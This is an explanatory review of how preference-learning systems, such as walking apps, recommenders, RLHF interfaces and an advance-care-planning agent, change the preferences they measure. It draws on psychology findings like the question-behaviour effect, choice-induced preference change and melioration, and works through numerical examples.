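# Temporal feedback in preference elicitation: when a system's prompts change the preferences it learns

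## How a system's prompts change what it later learns

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants, by asking them or observing their choices, in order to assist them. A music service does this when it logs which songs a listener skips, a health app when it checks whether the user gets up after a reminder to walk, and a software assistant when it asks how long its answers should be. The system then uses the results to decide what to do next for that person.

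Most methods assume that preferences already exist and stay fixed during measurement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice in artificial intelligence as modelling human preferences with one static reward function, a numerical score for outcomes that represents what a person wants. But preferences change, and the system causes some of the change. Temporal feedback is the loop in which a present prompt changes later preferences or answers, which then change later prompts. A prompt here is any question, reminder, suggestion or recommendation that the system gives the user, not the text a user types into a chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that if interaction helps to form preferences, the system becomes part of the process that generates the signals it learns from.

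### The loop

HeartSteps, a phone app that encourages people to walk, is a small, well-documented example. At each decision time, the software uses the user's context (the hour, the weather, and how much the user has moved lately) to set the probability of sending a walking suggestion, then either sends one or doesn't. A wristband counts the user's steps, and the algorithm uses the count to revise its estimate of the contexts in which this user is receptive. According to *A Diffusion-Model Subpopulation Digital Twin for Mobile Health Deployment* (2026), the revised estimate and the user's current context determine the probability of the next suggestion.

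Commercial platforms have the same feedback loop. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains in its literature review that recommendations shape what people do, and that this behaviour becomes training data for the model's next update. Assistants that speak up unasked must decide throughout the day whether to prompt the user or stay silent. *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026) describes a design in which an assistant learns each user's preferences about these interruptions from feedback, and allows that the preferences may change as the user interacts with the assistant.

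The terms "policy" and "horizon" come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which software acts, scores the results and adjusts. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal definitions. A policy is the system's rule for choosing an action in each situation, and the horizon is the number of future steps whose results the system counts when it chooses. If R<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t and H is the horizon, the best policy is the one with the highest expected value of R<sub>1</sub> + R<sub>2</sub> + … + R<sub>H</sub>.

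In the second and third HeartSteps deployments, the reward was the logarithm of the step count in the 30 minutes after each decision, plus a correction for later effects that the team had estimated from the first deployment. The algorithm looked only one step ahead. A longer horizon could in principle have captured how a suggestion affects the user's later activity and patience, but each participant's data were too sparse and noisy to learn those effects reliably.

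In a contextual bandit, which is a problem with a horizon of one, Gazi and colleagues' diagram has no arrow from the system's action to the user's next state. Temporal feedback is the effect that this arrow would represent. A prompt affects the system's estimate through the user's answer, and it can also affect the person who will give the next answer. The reviews behind *Bias due to MEasurement Reactions In Trials to improve health (MERIT)* found that merely questioning people can alter their behaviour, though the effects are typically small. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, add that behaviour and preference cause each other, so someone who takes a walk because the system suggested it may come to like walking a little more.

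Some designers use this path on purpose. Choi, Hung and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Affective Associations With Physical Activity via a Message-Based mHealth Intervention (WalkToJoy)*, ran a six-week trial in which 49 adults aged 40 or over received text messages suggesting a walk. Some participants also received an animated picture of a cute animal with each message, in the hope that repeated pairing would make walking itself feel pleasant, a technique psychologists call evaluative conditioning. Participants' ratings of how they felt about walking rose by roughly 0.5 to 0.7 points on a seven-point scale, but the trial had no unprompted group for comparison. The randomized comparison between the two kinds of message is better evidence, and it found that the pictures raised anticipated enjoyment by 0.345 points over identical text without them, with a p-value (0.046) just under the customary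 threshold.

The HeartSteps team is moving in the same direction. In *Digital Twins for Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs)*, Gazi, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain that the next version will target attitudes toward physical activity instead of step counts, because attitudes are more closely tied to whether people keep exercising. A trial with the HeartSteps app is scheduled to begin in autumn 2026, with 75 people using the system for 36 weeks. In *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance*, Liu, Cho and colleagues (2026) make the reward for this trial a weekly measure of how participants feel about being active, so the system scores higher when a user comes to like exercise more.

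### Four weeks of suggested walks

In a hypothetical example, an app sends a user ten walking suggestions a week, and she accepts 40% of them in the first week. Each week of prompting raises her acceptance rate by 5 percentage points, so she accepts 45% in the second week, 50% in the third and 55% in the fourth, and her rate is 60% by the end of the fourth week. Assume that if the app had not prompted her during the month, she would still have had a 40% chance of accepting a single suggestion at the end of it.

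The log now holds 40 suggestions and, on average, 19 acceptances. A system that assumes fixed tastes treats these as 40 draws from one unchanging probability, so its best estimate is 19/40, or 47.5%. That is neither the user's rate without prompting nor her rate now, though it was roughly her rate around the middle of the month. More data would not help. After eight weeks at the same pace, the average would be 57.5% and her current rate 80%, so the gap between them would have grown from 12.5 points to 22.5.

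The error then affects the next round of prompts. If the app keeps sending suggestions only to people it estimates accept at least half of them, it will drop a user who currently accepts 60% but whose estimate is still below half. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well language models keep track of changing users over long conversations, describes the general mistake, in which a score that still depends on an earlier preference ranks answers by a reward that no longer matches what the user wants.

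Giving recent weeks more weight would bring the estimate close to 60%, which is enough for many purposes, but it would not recover the 40% baseline. The baseline is the course a person's preferences would have taken without the system, or under a stated reference policy. Influence is the difference between the actual course and the baseline that the system has caused, which here is 20 points by the end of the month. The first week's rate can serve as the baseline only because the example assumes that nothing else was going on. If the month had been April and the weather alone had brought her to 50%, the influence would be 10 points and the log would look the same.

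Outside constructed examples, someone has to choose and estimate the baseline. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose using the way a user's preferences would evolve under random recommendations, as an approximation to having no recommender. They also hold that any recommender policy will have some influence. In their simulations, a long-horizon policy drove users' preferences toward one spot, and a short-sighted policy did so to a lesser degree.

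The horizon determines whether the app's reward includes the effect of changing the user. Suppose the reward is the number of accepted walks. With a horizon of one week, the first ten suggestions are worth four walks. A horizon of four weeks also rewards the app for changing the user. The same suggestions are then worth five and a half walks, because the 5 points they add lead to an extra half walk in each of the three following weeks.

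*HabitWalk* (Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked the habit of taking a brisk daily walk in 24 people over 105 days. The growth curves differed greatly between people, so real people do not gain a steady 5 points a week.

### Five readings of a changed answer

The log records that the acceptance rate rose, but not why. The rise has at least five possible explanations, and the best next prompt depends on which is correct.

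The user may accept more often because she has new information. She finds out that ten minutes is enough to reach the park, but what she wants from an afternoon hasn't changed. Kanwal and Tran model beliefs and preferences separately, with one variable for a person's beliefs about the world and another for preferences. Carroll and colleagues, in the 2024 paper, combine beliefs, preferences and emotions into a single "cognitive state" because all of them affect how a person evaluates an action. That is simpler to handle, but it does not by itself distinguish informing a user from changing what she wants.

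Or she has come to like walking. This is a true preference shift, meaning a change in what a person wants rather than in what they say or know.

Her way of answering may have changed without any change in what she likes. "Accept" used to mean that she was leaving now, and may now mean that the suggestion is a nice idea for later. Choi and colleagues saw something similar when participants took the messages as reminders for the whole day, and step counts did not rise significantly in the four hours after a suggestion. Health researchers call the wider problem response shift. According to the history in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, Howard and colleagues coined the term in 1979, after people rated themselves as more dogmatic following a programme meant to make them less so, although they said in interviews that it was beneficial. Howard attributed the higher ratings to a change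 in their internal standard for dogmatism.

The definition in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* covers three such changes. A respondent may recalibrate the scale, change how much importance they give the components of the thing rated, or redefine the thing altogether. A change in importance is very close to a change in preference, and the border between the two is not sharp. Even where the two are distinct, data rarely show which has occurred. Stone, Schneider and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* that most studies cannot tell real change from changed reporting, because they would need an objective measurement of the thing reported. A step counter offers a partial check on accepted walks, but no such device exists for enjoyment, so a change in the WalkToJoy ratings could be either a real change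 in enjoyment or a change in how users report it.

Fatigue usually lowers the acceptance rate, but it can also raise it. Suppose that in the first week the user answers all ten suggestions and accepts four. By the fifth week she answers only five of the ten, mostly those that arrive as she is putting on her shoes, and accepts three. If the app discards unanswered suggestions, her acceptance rate rises from 40% to 60% even though her walks fall from four to three.

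Tired users may also keep answering questions without reading them. Stone and colleagues cite a study in which speeded responses rose from 3% to 8% over 49 questionnaires in seven days. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) therefore includes a daily level of engagement in its model of HeartSteps. Too many notifications or surveys reduce engagement, and lower engagement weakens the effect of later suggestions.

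Liu and colleagues also include a burden pathway alongside the beneficial one in their system. They treat an unanswered survey as evidence of how useful the person finds the system. Once they have accounted for that, they assume the missing answer gives no further evidence of how the person feels about exercise. They call this a working assumption. It could fail because someone who has begun to dread exercise might skip questions about it even if she finds the system useful.

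Finally, the user may reply strategically, to steer the system. She may accept a morning suggestion she doesn't intend to follow so that the app will stop bothering her in the evening. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for this with 750 people and a music player they had built. They told some participants, chosen at random, that the algorithm relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes", and told others that it relied mainly on how long they listened. The first group used the buttons 1.9 times as much. Because assignment was random, the gap is plausibly due to participants' beliefs about how the algorithm would use a click rather than to differences in musical taste. In a survey afterwards, nearly half the participants reported adapting their behaviour to steer the platforms they normally use, and some said they ignore content they like to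 avoid getting too much of it.

### Changed for the better, without having agreed

Suppose the user in the example really has come to like walking. She is probably healthier for it, and if someone asks her at the end of the month whether she minds, she may well say she is glad. But when she installed the app she agreed to reminders, and nobody asked whether she wanted her tastes changed. Her later approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the prompts helped produce the preferences she now judges by. Carroll and colleagues raise the same difficulty in 2024 with Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later tells it to forget the rule.

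The conflict also affects the preference estimate. Personalization usually targets the currently inferred preferences, a practice that *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticizes. An app that tracked this user accurately would serve the 60% and treat the effect of its own influence as her wish, while one that kept to the 40% would ignore what she wants now. If the app had sent no prompts, it would not have influenced her, but she would have missed the walks. Kanwal and Tran consider influence on preferences unavoidable and not bad in itself, and they want designers to govern it.

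The user's view of being changed also matters. A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, including how they may be changed. She might wish she enjoyed walking and still object to how the system changes her. This is why Franklin and colleagues treat preferences about how preferences form as separate from preferences about which ones to have.

WalkToJoy shows that ordinary consent only partly answers this. Choi and colleagues obtained informed consent, let people withdraw at any time, and admitted only those who rated two statements, about wanting to be more active and wanting to walk more, at or above the midpoint of a five-point scale. But the animal pictures were meant to influence participants' feelings subconsciously. Someone can want to walk more without wanting to be conditioned to like it, and the screening statements did not cover that.

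## How asking and choosing change preferences

An app may change a user's tastes even if it only asks questions. A line of research in psychology holds that people often construct their preferences when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind, rather than retrieving them from memory. If so, the wording of a question, the questions before it and the form of the answer all help to determine the preference that the system records.

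### Preferences constructed on the spot

*Choice-induced preference change under a sequential sampling model framework* (Lee and Pezzulo, 2026) illustrates the effect of response format with two snacks. Someone rates a chocolate bar and an orange separately and gives both high marks, mostly for taste. When she then has to choose between them, she likes the taste of both, so she gives more thought to health and picks the orange. When she later rates the snacks again, she may still be thinking about health, and the orange now scores higher. She weighed taste and health differently in the first ratings and in the choice, and it is hard to say which reflected her real preference.

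Framing can shift an answer even when the format stays the same. *Do you truly feel pleasant?* reports an experiment in which researchers asked people how they felt at several points around a bout of exercise, wording the question positively, neutrally or negatively. Positive and neutral wording both drew more pleasant ratings than negative wording. If the next version of HeartSteps reworded its questions about feelings halfway through, it could record an improvement even if users felt no better.

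Earlier questions can affect later answers too. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* cites randomized studies in which people who had filled in a questionnaire about the consequences of illness reported more anxiety than people who had not. An app that asks about heart disease and then about mood may get a gloomier answer than one that asks about mood first. In *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes*, Long, Huberts and colleagues (2025) describe a related experiment in which a questionnaire's context changed what people said about an illness's impact.

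Answers sometimes change during questioning because people get better at noticing what they already feel or prefer, rather than because they construct new preferences. *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, a preregistered study, questioned people repeatedly in daily life. Participants became clearer over time about what they were feeling, but the study found no such reaction in their mood. A system that detected more consistent answers from them would have been wrong to infer that it had changed how they felt.

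### What a question does to behaviour

Asking people about a behaviour can also change whether they later do it, which psychologists call the question-behaviour effect. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, cite a study in which asking students whether they intended to exercise raised the share who reported exercising two months later from 14% to 26%. Across 116 published tests, they found an average effect of d = 0.24. Here d is the difference between the averages of the asked and unasked groups, divided by the standard deviation of individual scores, and a value of 0.2 is conventionally considered small.

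Later estimates are smaller still. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 randomized trials with about 104,000 participants and found a standardized difference of 0.06, down from 0.09 in the review it updated. In the six trials that were preregistered, meaning the researchers had recorded their plans in advance, the difference was −0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.04. Those six trials included about 59,000 participants, more than half of the total.

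The table shows what these figures would mean for the user in the four-week example, who starts with a 40% chance of accepting a walk. The calculations use the standard conversion from d to odds and assume each estimate applies to her.

| Evidence | Number of tests or trials | Standardized difference | Her 40% chance becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues, all tests | 116 | 0.24 | 51% |
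| Miles and colleagues, all trials | 43 | 0.06 | 43% |
| Miles and colleagues, trials without preregistration | 37 | 0.09 | 44% |
| Miles and colleagues, preregistered trials | 6 | −0.02 | 39% |

Some of the drop from 0.24 to 0.06 comes from a difference in scope, since Wood's team included behaviour outside health, such as purchases, and studies without random assignment. The gap within the newer review, between 0.09 and −0.02, is more informative. Publication bias would produce such a gap. The results of small trials vary a good deal by chance, and if those with high results are published and the rest are not, the published average will exceed the true effect even if every trial was conducted honestly. A preregistered trial is less likely to disappear from the record in this way. Miles and colleagues also found a lopsided scatter of results across all 43 trials, which is another sign of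 missing studies.

They still lean toward a genuine effect because the 22 trials with a low risk of bias gave an estimate of 0.07, but concede that publication bias might account for it. Results also varied among the preregistered trials more than chance would explain. These trials covered drinking, sexual behaviour, cancer screening, health checks and organ donation, so the questions may have worked for some behaviours and not for others. The safest conclusion is that a single questionnaire changes the average person's behaviour very little, if at all. Even the top of the preregistered range, 0.04, would take the user only from 40% to about 42%.

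The five trials on physical activity are the most relevant to an app that promotes walking. They gave a more encouraging estimate of 0.21, which would take the user to 49%, but they had fewer than 1,200 participants in total and none was preregistered. Long and colleagues' review of questionnaires given to patients also found a favourable effect, with outcomes such as attending a health check 17% more likely after a questionnaire. That estimate rests on 13 interventions from seven articles, none newer than 2018, so it does little to offset the large preregistered trials.

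The average effect can be near zero even when people's behaviour changes in opposite directions. One proposed explanation of the effect is that a question brings an existing attitude to mind, and the person then acts on it more consistently. After a question about walking, people who like it would walk more and people who dislike it would walk less. Wood and colleagues cite studies in which questions did reduce a behaviour among people with negative attitudes toward it. If this explanation is right, the question changes behaviour without changing the preference.

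Asking about a behaviour may instead remind people of a standard they have failed to meet, so that they act to relieve the discomfort. Or it may lead them to imagine the behaviour and later mistake the ease of imagining it for an inclination to do it. An experiment with fatty food fits the second explanation, because people who probably disliked such food responded more strongly to a question about avoiding it than to one about eating it. Wood's team found little support for any of these mechanisms in their own analysis. However, they had to test them indirectly, for example by having raters judge how uncomfortable participants would probably have felt, so the analysis doesn't rule them out.

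### What a choice does to liking

Many systems learn by offering two options and recording which one the user picks. Since the 1950s psychologists have suspected that such a choice also changes how much people like the options. The standard test is the free-choice design, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. Participants rate a set of items, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. Typically the chosen item goes up and the rejected one goes down. Researchers call the widening gap the spreading of alternatives:

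spread = (change in the rating of the chosen item) − (change in the rating of the rejected item)

The traditional explanation is cognitive dissonance. Turning down something good is uncomfortable, so people persuade themselves that it wasn't so good after all.

Chen and Risen (2010) pointed out that the free-choice design would produce a spread in ratings even if nobody's liking had changed. As Izuma and Murayama (2013) argue in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, ratings are imperfect measures of liking, so two items with the same rating are often not equally liked. The choice reveals which item the person already liked more, and that item tends to score higher when it is rated again.

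Suppose the walking app asks its user to rate routes from 1 to 10. Her true liking is 6 for the park and 8 for the river, and it never changes. Each rating she gives is equally likely to be one point too low, right, or one point too high. One day she overrates the park and underrates the river, so both get a 7. The app treats them as a tie and asks her to choose. She picks the river three times out of four.

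Her errors the next time are independent of the first ones and average out to zero, so the expected second ratings are 6 for the park and 8 for the river. If she chose the river, the chosen route has gained a point and the rejected route has lost one, which is a spread of +2. If she chose the park, the spread is −2. The expected spread is therefore

0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × (−2) = 1 point,

although her liking never moved. Had a coin decided which route to call "chosen", the expected spread would have been zero.

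Izuma and Murayama simulated the full design 10,000 times with fixed preferences and again found a false spread, which was clear after hard choices and barely noticeable after easy ones. Dissonance theory predicts the same pattern, which may be why the flaw went unnoticed for half a century.

Chen and Risen tried one of several corrections by adding a control group that rated the items twice before choosing. A choice cannot affect a rating that someone has already given, so any spread in this group must be an artifact. The user above would still show a one-point spread. In their first study, the normal order (rate, choose, rate again) produced no more spread than the control order. In a second study, which made the choice feel more important, the difference was marginal (p = 0.06).

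Another correction is to make the choice uninformative. Sharot and colleagues told participants that two holiday destinations would flash on a screen for two milliseconds, and asked them to pick one. The screen showed only nonsense strings, so the picks could not reveal any taste. Participants still raised their ratings of the destination they thought they had picked, but not when a computer chose for them.

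Izuma and Murayama combined the four adequately corrected studies they could find and got an effect of d = 0.26, compared with 0.61 in an earlier review of uncorrected studies. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later pooled 43 studies with 2,191 participants, all using designs free of the artifact, and found d = 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49). They found no evidence that publication bias explained the effect. This is good evidence that choosing can change how people rate things. Still, the studies average only about 51 participants each, and after the experience with the question-behaviour effect, large preregistered trials would be more reassuring than a statistical check on the published studies.

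One randomized trial has tested the narrower claim that choosing alone changes preferences, and it found no effect. In *Does choice change preferences?*, Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021) split people into two groups and paid them to choose between simple gambles. One group saw a set of target gambles next to obviously worse ones, so they chose the targets. The other group saw the targets next to obviously better gambles, so they rejected the targets. Everyone then chose between each target and a new gamble that was neither clearly better nor clearly worse. Among the 586 people analyzed, those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

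The two results are compatible. An obvious choice involves no trade-off, so people have no discomfort to relieve and no reason to think about what matters to them. The gambles also came with exact odds and prizes, so people had less to construct than they would when evaluating a holiday destination. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, but it suggests that clicking on an option does little by itself to change preferences.

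Lee and Holyoak (2023), in *Transient Value Refinements During Deliberation Facilitate Choice*, studied when the change happens. In two of their groups, online participants rated snacks on a 100-point scale before, during and after choosing between them in pairs. The spread during the choice was 4.0 points in one group and 6.5 in the other, but only about 2 points remained in either group by the final ratings. Much of the shift therefore came before the decision and faded within a session of about 45 minutes.

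The figure of 6.5 is probably inflated. In that group, the snack with the higher rating counted as the chosen one, so any error in the rating also affected which snack counted as chosen. Lee and Holyoak concluded from simulations that noise could not fully explain their results, and Lee and Pezzulo give another reason to think so. If noise were the only cause, ratings made before a choice should contain as much information about it as ratings made afterwards, but in data from several earlier studies, the later ratings contained more.

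These findings fit the example of the chocolate bar and the orange, in which a hard choice makes people consider things they had neglected, and some of those considerations stay with them. Whether this counts as a preference shift depends on how one defines the term. The person has learned nothing new about oranges, but she now gives health more weight in her ratings. However, a change that halves before the session ends is a weak basis for inferring what someone will want next month.

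A system that asks users to compare options it can't yet rank is selecting apparent ties, just as the free-choice design does. The widening gap between later ratings comes partly from preferences users already had and partly from the comparison itself, so attributing all of it to the comparison would overestimate the system's influence, and attributing none of it would underestimate that influence.

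### Changing the answer through the interface

Some researchers now deliberately use the interface to influence people's answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains software on people's comparisons. Someone picks the better of two samples of behaviour, and an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain the picks. The algorithm needs a preference model, an assumption about how people's values lead to their choices. Researchers usually try to make this model fit how people choose, but Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to choose as the model assumes.

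Participants learned a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its goal. They then compared pairs of short paths. One preference model assumes that people favour the path that collects more points. Another assumes that they favour the path with less regret, meaning the one whose moves are closer to the best available. A clumsy path that reaches the goal scores more points than an efficient path that has not yet reached it, but the efficient path has less regret.

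The team tried three ways of influencing the answers. Showing people each path's points or regret moved their answers toward the model based on that quantity, with about 40 people per group. Training people to calculate one of the two quantities had the same effect, with ten people per group. The third experiment changed only the wording of the question, with nine people per group. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" shifted answers toward the points model by a small but statistically significant amount. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to shift answers toward the regret model, but its effect was not statistically significant.

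It was also hard to word questions so that they shifted answers toward the intended model. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to favour a third model shifted answers significantly toward the regret model instead.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they changed only how people expressed their preferences, not the underlying reward function. That is convincing for this game because the rules fixed what each coin and move was worth, so participants had few tastes of their own to change. The reworded questions also asked about something different, and a person can prefer one path while judging, without contradiction, that the other shows better decisions.

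The same assurance would be harder to give where rules don't define what things are worth. If people construct their preferences partly from the considerations that a question brings up, then training them to weigh only immediate outcomes might affect what they care about afterwards. The experiment doesn't test that, but it does show that the interface can produce a close match between answers and a model, so the match alone doesn't prove that the model describes the person. A closer match also didn't always help the algorithm. After training on points, the answers fitted the points model better, but the reward functions learned from them performed comparatively poorly.

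In advance care planning, people set out which treatments they would want if they became too ill to decide. Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, had 15 people aged 40 and over train an AI agent, built on the language model GPT-4o, to make such decisions for them. Participants entered their goals of care and rated how they would trade a longer life against pain and cost. In each of five rounds, they read about a medical situation, said whether they would want resuscitation, and only then saw the agent's recommendation and reasoning. They could revise their settings before each new round.

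Nine of the 15 participants changed at least one preference during the process. Goals of care and the trade-offs over pain and cost changed most, while what people valued in daily life stayed fairly stable. After a scenario about long dependency and a nursing home, one participant lowered both trade-off ratings from 5 to 1 and called resuscitation a "burdensome life-prolonging measure".

Not all nine should be counted as preference shifts. The scenarios ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, and someone who wants resuscitation in the first case but not the last may have held the same conditional preference throughout. Participants attributed 57 of their 75 decisions to details of the scenario. Some also changed their settings deliberately to steer the agent's reasoning, much as the listeners in the music experiment used the buttons they believed the algorithm tracked.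 Others may have formed a view on something they had never had reason to consider. One participant said it felt as if the agent was training her to plan her care properly, rather than the other way round.

The response format also caused problems. One participant complained that answering yes or no was hard because his answer depended on the conditions. An answer that changes between rounds may therefore reflect a conditional view forced into a binary choice.

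In nine of the 75 decisions, the agent recommended the opposite of what the participant had just chosen, and the participant then said that the recommendation matched what they would want. These decisions are the best candidates for real influence by the agent. Sim and colleagues take them as a sign that the influence ran in both directions. The participants may have changed their preferences, corrected a choice because the agent's reasoning brought up something they had overlooked, or merely deferred to a fluent explanation from a system presented as personalized. The study had no comparison group that reconsidered its decisions without the agent. Asking the same people about the same scenarios some weeks later, with no recommendation on the screen, would show whether they still held their new answers.

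## How earlier choices change the value of later ones

A choice can also affect later ones through its consequences. A person who skips exercise for two weeks finds the next session harder. Money spent this month cannot earn interest next month, and someone who watches short clips every evening may struggle to sit through a film. In each case the person repeatedly chooses between two activities, and how good each one feels depends on how often she has chosen each one so far.

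Herrnstein and Prelec (1991), in *Melioration*, call these distributed choices. People's complaints about their own behaviour seem to concentrate on such choices, such as working too hard, exercising too little, overeating or overspending. Herrnstein and Prelec explain this with the theory of melioration, in which people choose whichever option is more rewarding at the moment and neglect how that choice affects later rewards. The resulting pattern can be reliably worse by the person's own standards. They expect people to do too little of anything that becomes more rewarding the more they do it, and too much of anything whose value depends on how often they do it in an addiction-like way.

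Economists call a cost or benefit that falls on other people an externality. An internality is an effect of a person's present choice on their own later payoffs that they don't consider. Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues (1993), in *Utility Maximization and Melioration*, illustrate it with someone who can eat free hamburger or free caviar. He enjoys hamburger just as much however often he eats it, but he enjoys caviar less the more often he eats it. If he takes this into account, he rations the caviar so that he continues to enjoy it more than hamburger. A meliorator, who chooses whichever food is better at the moment, eats caviar until it is no better than hamburger and no longer a treat.

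### A walk or the sofa

Suppose the user of the walking app chooses each evening between a walk and the sofa. Let x be the share of her last ten evenings on which she walked. In points of enjoyment, the two options pay

sofa = 4 + 6x

walk = 1 + 6x

Fitness and better sleep make both kinds of evening more pleasant, so the points for each rise with x. On any given evening, the sofa gives her 3 points more than a walk. But she gets 7 points an evening if she always walks and only 4 if she never does. If she walks a constant share x of evenings, her average is x(1 + 6x) + (1 − x)(4 + 6x) = 4 + 3x, which is highest when she walks every evening.

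One walk loses her 3 points tonight, but it also counts toward x for the next ten evenings and adds 0.6 points to each, or 6 points in all. In tasks of this kind, the patient option is better in the long run if the total delayed effect exceeds the immediate difference (Neth, Sims and Gray, 2006, *Melioration Dominates Maximization*).

Herrnstein and colleagues use a weight, μ, to describe how much a person takes delayed effects into account, from 0 for a pure meliorator to 1 for someone who counts them in full. In the example, she walks only if 6μ is greater than 3, which means μ must be greater than 0.5. Users with weights of 0 and 0.4 therefore both stay in every evening, and their logs look the same, although the second user cares a good deal about the later effects.

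Trying the patient option for a few days is also discouraging. The table shows a user who starts walking every evening after at least ten evenings without a walk.

| Evening | Payoff from walking | Payoff had she stayed on the sofa throughout | Running total compared with the sofa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 4 | −3 |
| 5 | 3.4 | 4 | −9 |
| 6 | 4.0 | 4 | −9 |
| 10 | 6.4 | 4 | −3 |
| 11 | 7.0 | 4 | 0 |
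| 20 | 7.0 | 4 | +27 |

After ten evenings she is still behind. If she then gives up, her first evening back on the sofa is worth 10 points, more than any walk was, and that value takes ten evenings to fall back to 4. Both the attempt and the relapse seem to show her that walking was a mistake.

A system that learns from single choices makes the same error. It records that she chooses the sofa night after night and infers that she prefers it. That is right about each night taken alone, but if she cares only about enjoyment and were offered a choice between the two routines, she would choose the one that gives her an enjoyment of 7.

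A simple randomized experiment would also mislead the app. Suppose it picks walk or sofa at random each evening, she complies, and she rates the evening before bed. She walks about half the time, so her sofa evenings average 7 points and her walking evenings 4. The randomization is sound, and the app concludes that the sofa is better by 3 points. But if it then recommends the sofa every evening, her average falls from 5.5 during the test to 4. Comparing regular walkers with people who never walk would give the right answer in this example, but in practice the two groups may differ in many other ways.

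### The money machine

To find out when people meliorate, Herrnstein and colleagues paid volunteers to operate a "money machine" on a computer screen. In the usual version, each key press dropped a coin from the left or the right hopper. At any moment, one hopper paid better, but choosing it made later coins worse. Participants knew only that their earnings depended on their skill at running the machine. After practicing, they played for money and earned about $10 in a session.

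The third of the five experiments included a version very close to the walking example. The tempting coin was worth 6 + 6x tenths of a cent and the patient coin 3 + 6x, where x was again the share of the last ten choices given to the patient option. The gap and the slope are the same as in the example, but both coins are worth 2 more. The 20 people in this version mostly chose well, taking the tempting coin only about 30% of the time in the second half of the paid session.

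Another 24 people played a version in which every coin was worth one cent. The tempting coin always fell two seconds sooner than the other, but choosing it slowed down later coins from both hoppers. Always taking the fast coin would mean waiting six seconds for each coin, compared with four seconds for never taking it. These participants chose the fast coin almost 80% of the time. Herrnstein and colleagues suggest that a coin's value is easier to track than a delay because the value appears as a number, while players have to estimate the delay. If they are right, the effects of exercise on energy and mood should also be hard to track, since people don't see those as numbers either.

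Participants also chose better when payoffs depended on fewer of their past choices. In the first experiment, with 64 people, payoffs depended on either the last six choices or the last 20. On a scale where 0 is the meliorator's division of choices and 1 is the best possible division, participants averaged 0.81 with the short history and 0.67 with the long one. Most habits have much longer histories than 20 choices.

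Melioration could come from ignorance of the delayed effect or from impatience, and the fourth experiment tried to separate the two. Its 64 participants played the speed version once to gain coins and once to avoid losing them. When each coin was a loss, taking the fast coin was the right choice because it slowed the overall rate of loss, so impatience would have helped. Participants did slightly better with losses, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The length of the history again had a large effect, with people doing much better when only the last three choices counted than when the last ten did. Even the longer history covered less than a minute of play. These results point more toward ignorance than impatience, at least for a game with small stakes.

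### When patience is hard to discover

Sims, Neth and colleagues (2013) extend the argument from ignorance in *Melioration as Rational Choice*. They object that earlier researchers judged the players by what the experimenter knew. A player who does not know how the payoffs work has to learn from the results of her own choices, and even a perfectly rational learner might settle on the tempting option.

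The 12 participants made 800 choices each, with each choice winning either two cents or nothing. The chance of winning was 1/3 + (2/3)x for the tempting option and (2/3)x for the patient one. Multiplying both by nine gives 3 + 6x and 6x, the same trade-off as in the walking example. Seven people favoured the tempting option more than chance would explain, three favoured the patient option, and two showed no clear bias.

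The team then built a model of an ideal learner and gave it the same evidence each participant had seen. The model had to infer how many past choices mattered, which histories of choices were equivalent, and how likely each option was to win after each kind of history. Ten choices between two options can form 1,024 sequences, and the team didn't build in the rule that only the number of patient choices mattered. For about half the participants, the evidence they had seen by halfway through the game would have led the model to estimate that always choosing the tempting option would earn the most money. Participants who had seen better evidence for patience later chose the patient option more often.

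Even a learner who chose at random, and so tried both options about equally often, would have needed more than 20,000 choices to discover that the patient option was better in the long run. At the participants' pace, that would take nearly 24 hours in the laboratory. Favouring the patient option did not speed up learning, because the occasional tempting choice then followed a run of patient ones, so it nearly always won and looked even better.

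Choosing in streaks did help. A simulated learner that repeated its last choice three times out of four could learn the payoffs in about 800 choices, the number the participants had. A streak shows the payoff of a steady habit, whereas a mixture of choices mainly shows the payoff of one choice against the background of the others. The walking user would learn more from three weeks of nightly walks followed by three weeks without them than from six weeks of alternating. The first ten evenings of each streak would mislead her, but the last ten would show her 7 points against 4.

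The 20,000 figure depends on two features of the set-up. First, payoffs were random, whereas every choice in the 1993 experiments had a certain payoff, which makes learning much easier. Second, the ideal learner began with almost no assumptions. Sims and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to expect simple upward-sloping relationships, and that this bias would help them in this game. They also say their results have no bearing on whether smoking is rational, since many smokers know what it does to them.

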